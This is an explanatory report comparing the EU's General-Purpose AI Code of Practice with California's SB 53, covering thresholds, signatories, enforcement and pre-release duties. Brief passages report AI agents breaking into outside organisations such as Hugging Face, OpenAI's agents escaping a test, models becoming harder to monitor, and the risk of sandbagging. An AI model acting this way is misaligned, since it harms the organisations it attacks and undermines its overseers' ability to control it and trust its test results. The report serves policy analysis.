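# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53

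## Where the two sets of rules came from and which developers they cover

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that sets out how developers of large AI models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute that requires developers of the largest models to publish certain safety information and report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under both texts, a developer writes its own safety framework, which describes how it assesses and limits severe risks, and then has to follow it. The two are aimed at largely the same companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but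 use different criteria to determine which developers they cover.

### The EU code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. Every provider of such a model must, among other duties, have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to those models.

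The Act states these obligations in general terms, and companies can meet them by different technical means. The legislators left the detail to a code of practice, which the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), described as non-binding guidance on technical implementation. The Commission chose 13 independent experts to write it. More than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, small businesses, academics, AI safety experts and rightsholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an original plan of four drafting rounds ending in April 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May. After three drafts, the experts delivered the final text ten weeks late, which left companies 23 days to read it before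 their duties began.

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. Signing is optional. Most large developers signed, but Meta did not.

The duties themselves are mandatory and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. In 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose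 models, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill that Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, took through the Legislature in 2024. The bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, a total known as training compute. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the system down. The bill would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and created a state board with power to update the law's scope. If a model caused death or damage, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

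Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprinted in September, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to the bill's scope. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

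Newsom then asked a group of experts to develop a new approach based on evidence. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and it published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but it recommended a principle of "trust but verify". It argued that developers know the most about their own models, so the state should have them disclose the risks they find and how they manage them, and should give outsiders some way to check.

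Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers at AI companies and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate had passed it 37 to 0 in May. On 9 July he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would add the working group's recommendations to the bill. The timing was favourable because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to strike a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

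In July the Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require independent audits from 2030 and added a revenue threshold of $100 million to exempt start-ups. By 5 September the bill no longer required audits, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed this version 59 to 7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

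The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Many labour unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups also supported it, as did the University of California. Anthropic was the only developer of frontier models on the list of supporters. It wrote that it would have preferred a federal law, but supported SB 53 because the bill relied on disclosure rather than the technical mandates of SB 1047, and would write into law what Anthropic and several rivals already did by choice. It argued that without such a law, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

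The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and they wanted 60 days to correct violations. Their most substantial complaint was that the law should consider the model's risk rather than the developer's revenue, because a small company can build a dangerous model. They pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They could also cite the working group's report, which had cautioned against tests based on company size.

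### The coverage tests

The EU test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that it does if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer's revenue is not a factor. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include the size of the training data and the number of business users. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk.

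The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. A large frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 therefore becomes large on 1 January 2027.

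Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 threshold. The statute adds the compute used in the original training run to that used in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Otherwise, a company could stop the count before reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward after its initial training, and which can take a lot of compute. The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Read literally, the statute might count all of the original model's training compute towards that company's total. The trade groups asked the Legislature to clarify how the law treats such downstream developers, but the final text does not.

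Three invented developers, each offering its model in both Europe and California, show how the tests come apart.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue in the previous year | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer, all duties |
| B | 5 × 10^25 | $1 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties |

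Developer A meets every test and must do everything that either law requires. Developer B's training compute is five times the EU threshold but only half of California's. Its billion dollars of revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. If B used another 6 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and it would become a large frontier developer.

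Developer C has the bigger model but the smaller business. In Europe it has the same safety duties as A. In California it must publish a short transparency report covering items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and follow the rules on whistleblowers. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish any risk assessment. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so C would face no fine under the statute even if it published nothing.

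The trade groups were right that the revenue test leaves a gap. The Legislature left it deliberately. It conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, but left them for another bill. How much the gap matters depends on whether a company with modest revenue can afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and in 2025 few could. The working group also worried that revenue tests would cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. That cannot happen under SB 53, because the law does not apply to a company without a model above that threshold, whatever its revenue.

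### Whether 10^26 still marks the frontier

A practical advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can work out in advance whether they will cross it, and universities and start-ups can easily see that they will not. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited reach on such grounds and warns of a patchwork if each state picks its own definition. A Michigan bill, for example, would cover any company that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of compute.

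The threshold also rests on an assumption about how AI improves. According to the Assembly committee's September analysis, progress comes mostly from scaling, or spending more resources on training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most compute. Within weeks of the signing, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) questioned this assumption, warning that better algorithms might let companies train more capable and riskier models below the threshold. DeepSeek's models were already below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than American models. By outside estimates, only a few models then exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but the analysts expected other major developers to follow soon.

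Later evidence supports the warning more than the expectation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The rule on fine-tuning does not bring these models over the threshold, because Kaplan's figure already includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Another forum member noted there that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

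A single model above 10^26 operations is enough to make a company of Anthropic's size a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the duties apply only to its frontier models. The developer's framework has to cover those models, it must publish a transparency report when it releases one, and it must report incidents involving them. SB 53 would therefore let Anthropic release a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without any report. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but for a model of that size it does so by choice, and in its letter of support it had called reliance on choice fragile. The EU's presumption would still cover the same model, which is well above the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission could designate a model even below that threshold.

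Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thought the higher threshold had already left one serious event outside regulation, an AI agent's break-in at the developer platform Hugging Face that came to light in July 2026. He expected a lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, and he thought that was reasonable.

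Cost is a weak objection to the proposal because, with the $500 million revenue test still in place, a threshold of 10^25 would cover Developer B but not start-ups. If algorithms keep improving, though, capable models will eventually fall below 10^25 as well. McCandlish himself wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, in addition to the size of a training run.

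### Who can move the line

In Europe, Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and to add capability benchmarks. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

Similarly, the July version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but not to include companies that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 16 July, describes that version. The September amendments removed this power and instead require the California Department of Technology to advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The Legislature would have to pass another bill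 to change them.

The statute lists the factors the department must weigh, and some of them conflict. Developers should be able to tell early and easily whether the law covers them, which favours using compute as the measure, since nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it. But outsiders should also be able to verify the definitions, which is hard with compute because AI companies usually keep the figures secret. By McCandlish's account, outside estimates for Claude had generally been too high. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others (2026) count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

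## Signing the EU code or complying another way

A developer covered by the EU rules must decide whether to sign the code. The AI Act imposes the same duties either way, but signing changes how the company proves it has met them and how the AI Office checks.

### What a signature changes

The AI Office has told signatories that it will focus on whether they follow the code. It offered them greater predictability and less administration for signing, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign has to find its own way to comply and defend it. It must report its measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may treat adherence to the code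 as a mitigating factor.

Signatories also get regular contact with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. Meta does not take part because it declined to sign.

Under Article 53(4) of the Act, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 repeats this scheme for models with systemic risk. A law firm's note on Mondaq was therefore wrong to speak of a "presumption of compliance" for signatories. Crowell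 & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* correctly warned that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the code's own statement of objectives also does.

The distinction would matter in a dispute. If signing created a presumption, the Commission would have to rebut it before finding a breach. Because signing doesn't, the Commission could in principle decide that a company had followed every measure in the code and still broken the Act. That seems unlikely, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

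### The transparency and copyright chapters

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form for each model. The form covers details such as the model's architecture, its training data, and the compute and energy used to train it. Some of this information goes to companies that build products on the model. The rest stays on file until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The signatory must update the form as needed and keep old versions for ten years, but does not have to publish any of this information.

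The copyright chapter mostly covers how developers collect text and images from the web. A signatory's crawlers must not get around paywalls, must avoid known piracy sites, and must obey machine-readable signals that opt a site out of AI training. The signatory also promises to take proportionate steps to stop its models from reproducing protected works, and to give rightsholders a way to complain. The Act requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs in particular. It also requires every provider, signatory or not, to publish a summary of its training data.

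### Which companies signed

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, a day after the code was published, that it intended to sign, and presented the decision alongside plans to expand in Europe. Anthropic followed on 21 July, saying that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported, and fitted its existing safety policy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Amazon and Microsoft were both among the 26 names on the Commission's first list of signatories on 1 August.

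Mistral, the leading French developer, also signed the code, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined dozens of European business leaders in early July in asking for a two-year pause in the Act. But earlier in the year he had argued that Europe's fragmented market and slow adoption of AI were bigger problems than regulation, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

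Google signed the code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the final text was better than the first version, but that the Act and the code could still slow AI in Europe. He was worried about departures from existing copyright law, slower approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, went further the next day and signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and must show the Commission by other means that it does so. Its choice is the clearest evidence that a company could accept the code's most demanding chapter and reject the other two.

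Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn on 18 July that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act, and he cited the European companies that had asked for a pause. Mistral had also asked for a pause but signed the code.

By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only one chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and the other large Chinese developers have not signed. Any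 of them that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties as Meta and must also explain how it meets them.

### Whether the code goes too far or not far enough

The Commission says the code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", according to the official wording quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This is legally correct because a voluntary document cannot add to a statute, and Meta remains bound only by the Act.

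Meta's complaint is stronger when applied to companies that sign. They accept measures the Act does not mention, such as a complaints desk for rightsholders and steps to stop a model from reproducing protected works, and the AI Office then supervises their compliance with those measures. The code may also affect companies that do not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that these companies must show that their own methods are as effective as the code's, which would make the code the standard for everyone. They also think American courts may treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence, though they cite no case in which a court has done so.

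Meta's refusal to sign may not have depended on the details of the final text. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the company had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

Nemitz and Oueslati's main charge, published on 30 June 2025, was instead that the Commission had given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft, after about 1,000 participants had worked on the code in the open. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. In their view, officials had made American signatures the measure of the code's success, so companies could extract concessions by threatening not to sign.

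The incentive the essay describes is real, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI lobbied to soften the text, and Walker's remark that the code had improved since the first version shows that at least Google liked the direction of the changes. But the essay appeared before the final text, and it does not identify a provision that the companies removed in those meetings. It makes a good case that the process was unfair, but a weaker one that the process changed the result. The essay's charge is also compatible with Meta's, because the drafters could have weakened the code under pressure and still left in measures more specific than anything in the Act.

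### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to take corrective measures and have models withdrawn from the market, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A regulation in force since 10 August covers the procedure, including the technical access that providers must grant and the selection of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models.

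The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developer A from the earlier table, with $2 billion in revenue, could owe up to $60 million. For Developer C, with $100 million in revenue, 3% would be $3 million, so the €15 million maximum applies, which is more than a tenth of its revenue. In California, A could owe at most $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions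 about their safety duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

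Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but reporters soon identified two. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office had found insufficient. In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

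Both companies are full signatories, so signing does not exempt a company from the AI Office's scrutiny. Public information does not show whether signatories are treated more leniently. Virkkunen said that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months, but she did not say whether those developers had signed. Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model, so the promise to treat adherence as a mitigating factor remained untested.

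Critics think the office is moving too slowly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. The office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. The difficulty is also partly legal, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. In November, The Future Society and two other groups asked EU leaders to support the full range of sanctions. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. More staff would help with this whether or not a company had signed the code, since a signatory's claim to follow it also needs checking.

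### OpenAI's request to California

On 11 August 2025, ten days after OpenAI appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories, its chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom while SB 53 was before the Legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to consider developers compliant with state requirements once they signed the EU code, a similar framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks.

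Lehane argued that overlapping rules would burden American companies while Chinese rivals ignored them, and that a state could not carry out safety tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise. The second point is fair, but CAISI could do that testing whether or not California required companies to publish anything.

Lehane asked California to accept a company's signature on the EU code as sufficient, without any finding that the company had kept its promises. Even full adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance in the EU, so California would have given a signature more legal weight than the EU does. The public would also have lost information, because signatories send reports on their models to the AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires developers to publish theirs. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the critic nomadsvagabonds called the request "regulatory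 arbitrage", meaning an attempt to pick the more convenient regulator.

The Legislature adopted a much narrower provision. SB 53 allows the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal rules instead, but failing to meet them violates SB 53. The provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer that uses it must still publish its safety framework and transparency reports. Neither the EU code nor any other foreign rule can qualify.

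The EU has no equivalent clause for California's law. Meta could offer the safety framework it writes for SB 53 as part of its evidence that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission would have to decide whether that was adequate.

OpenAI's position had changed by August 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, including before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

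## What a developer must do before releasing a model

Developer A from the earlier table has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, so both sets of rules apply to it. Suppose it has signed the EU code and plans to release the model in Europe and California on 1 March 2027. The EU code requires A to find the model's risks acceptable before release and to justify that finding to the AI Office. SB 53 requires A to publish its own safety framework and follow it, but sets no standard of acceptable risk.

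### Assessing the risks under the EU code

The EU steps come from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the chapter, and the European Commission published the code. A starts by writing its safety framework. A must explain in it how it will assess its models, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as the risk grows. A must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

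A must formally approve the framework at least two weeks before release, here by 15 February, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the test for systemic risk. The four-week limit will usually expire first, because A has to notify the Commission soon after the model passes the EU's compute threshold, and a training run of this size passes it one-thirtieth of the way through. A must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

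During training, A runs quick tests at points it has set in the framework. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, which begins with identifying the risks. Every signatory must consider four. The first is that the model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The second is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. A must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health, and write scenarios describing how each risk could lead to harm.

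Next, A tests the model. The tests must bring out its full abilities, so for cyber offence the testers need at least the skill and tools of a plausible attacker. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so A's testers should have the model by 1 February. A then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

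A compares the results with the risk tiers in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. Suppose A's next cyber tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated break-ins. The code requires a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail, so A might act as if the tier began at 40%. If the new model scores 44%, A has to add the safeguards that its framework prescribes for that tier.

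A developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. For example, it could limit access to vetted users or train the model to refuse certain requests.

A developer must also protect the model from theft. The security has to withstand insiders, including the model itself, and outside groups. The chapter describes an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. These security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download.

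### Outside evaluators and the Model Report

In addition to the developer's own tests, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The developer must give them enough access, information and time to do so.

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter exempts A from this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code was published. The new model must not create any materially different risk scenario, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. A must also know the reference model in detail, so it will usually have to choose one of its own. The exemption saves A from repeating the work for a smaller version of an existing model, but would not cover a new flagship that outperforms everything A has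 assessed.

The appendix also excuses A from outside testing if A searched early for testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A must then treat the lack of outside testing as a further uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

By the day of release, A must give the AI Office its Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes the evaluation results, any reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. If the AI Office considers A to be acting in good faith, A can submit a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later, in this case by 22 March.

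While the model is among A's most capable, A must update the report at least every six months, so the first update is due by 1 September. It can skip an update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will follow within a month. If A deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its original justification, it must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the new version.

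A developer must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) complained that this condition significantly limits public scrutiny.

### What SB 53 requires

California's rules are shorter. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires A to publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, when it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased models and how it manages risks from using models internally. The law does not specify what the approach has to be. If A's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, A breaks the law by skipping those tests, but it can skip them legally if the framework says only that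 A will use outside experts when it sees fit. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making precise promises, although the public can at least see the vague ones.

A developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A must also publish a transparency report by the day of release. The report must include the basic facts required of every frontier developer, along with a summary of A's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A can put all this in a system card, the document in which many developers already describe a new model's abilities and risks. A may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those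 concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, for instance to write code or do research. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that A sets. California goes further than the EU here. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the code's drafts, pointed out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that the AI Act covers only models on the EU market. A company could therefore keep a model for its own research and never submit a Model Report on it. Papadatos considers internal models a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

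SB 53 also forbids A from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Violating any of these duties can cost A up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of its annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

The September amendments weakened the July 2025 version of the bill by dropping the audits, lowering the maximum fine, and replacing public disclosure of internal-use assessments with the confidential summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The loss of the audits matters most, because a law that holds companies to their own promises depends on somebody checking whether they keep them. California now relies mainly on employees and on what the Attorney General can find out. An Illinois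 law signed in July 2026 goes further, requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### How much the EU rule binds

Under the EU's rule, A chooses the tiers that determine whether a risk is acceptable, so the rule may be less strict than it looks next to California's. If A had set its cyber tier at 70% instead of 50%, a model that scored 44% would have needed no extra safeguards. The Future Society said the final text gave companies "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", according to Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*.

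In other industries, regulators make this choice instead of companies. Papadatos cited the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. He wanted regulators to eventually set similar limits for AI, but accepted that the science was too young to define them for every risk.

The code makes it harder for a developer to relax its tiers just before a release, but does not rule it out. CSET thought that fixing the tiers in advance would at least prevent this. A developer can update its framework when it considers this appropriate, and nothing in the chapter expressly forbids an update in the last two weeks before release. But it would have to record what it changed and why, and show the AI Office the new version within five business days.

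The main constraint is that A must persuade the AI Office that its tiers keep the risk acceptable. A does not need the office's approval before release, and with the extension the office may not see the full report until three weeks afterwards. Pour Demain, a policy group, warned that risky models could therefore reach the market without the necessary checks. Since August 2026 the office has been able to order changes or have a model withdrawn, so a weak justification is now risky for the company. How often the office uses these powers will depend on whether it has enough experts to challenge what companies send it.

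### How safety specialists judged the two texts

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world" in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also said that the chapter's success depended on the Commission. They asked for regular reviews of the text, a team to follow technical trends, and an AI safety unit of 100 people, more than twice its size in autumn 2026.

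Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, also considered the code a major success. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice* (2025), he argued that companies had until then picked which risks to test for, and that no company was better than the others on every point. The code gave them a common list. It also required them to write down the scenarios behind their thresholds and estimate the likelihood of harm, which they had rarely done in public. The rules on internal governance surprised him most. Under these rules, a company should make a senior executive responsible for managing each risk and have someone outside research and product development monitor the process.

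Campos expected the code to improve the best companies more than the worst, because the worst would do the minimum and the EU alone would struggle to stop them. He guessed roughly that companies would have to fulfil at least 75% of the commitments by mid-2026, though he doubted that the security measures would be ready. Outsiders cannot easily check this forecast because most of the evidence is in confidential reports. But the AI Office made its first formal requests in August 2026, and they covered model theft and outside evaluators' access, so the office evidently still lacked some answers it wanted on two of the harder commitments.

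The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) claimed less novelty for the code, noting that it formalised some existing practices, such as publishing safety frameworks and system cards. It suggested that a similar American law "may no longer be a priority for AI safety" because the leading companies would probably comply with the code. Campos, by contrast, thought the code's biggest gaps were whistleblower protection and public transparency, and hoped that other jurisdictions would fill them. SB 53, signed six weeks after his talk appeared, dealt with both. Such a law is still useful alongside the code, because most of what companies tell the AI Office never reaches the public.

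A group of EU lawmakers criticised the final EU text for late cuts and weaker rules on risk assessment, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association still said it placed a disproportionate burden on companies.

Transformer described the July draft of SB 53 as an "even lighter touch version" of the EU code, and the September amendments made it lighter still. After the signing, Benj Edwards of Ars Technica wrote in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* (2025) that the law did not mandate actual safety testing. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. KQED made a similar judgement in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

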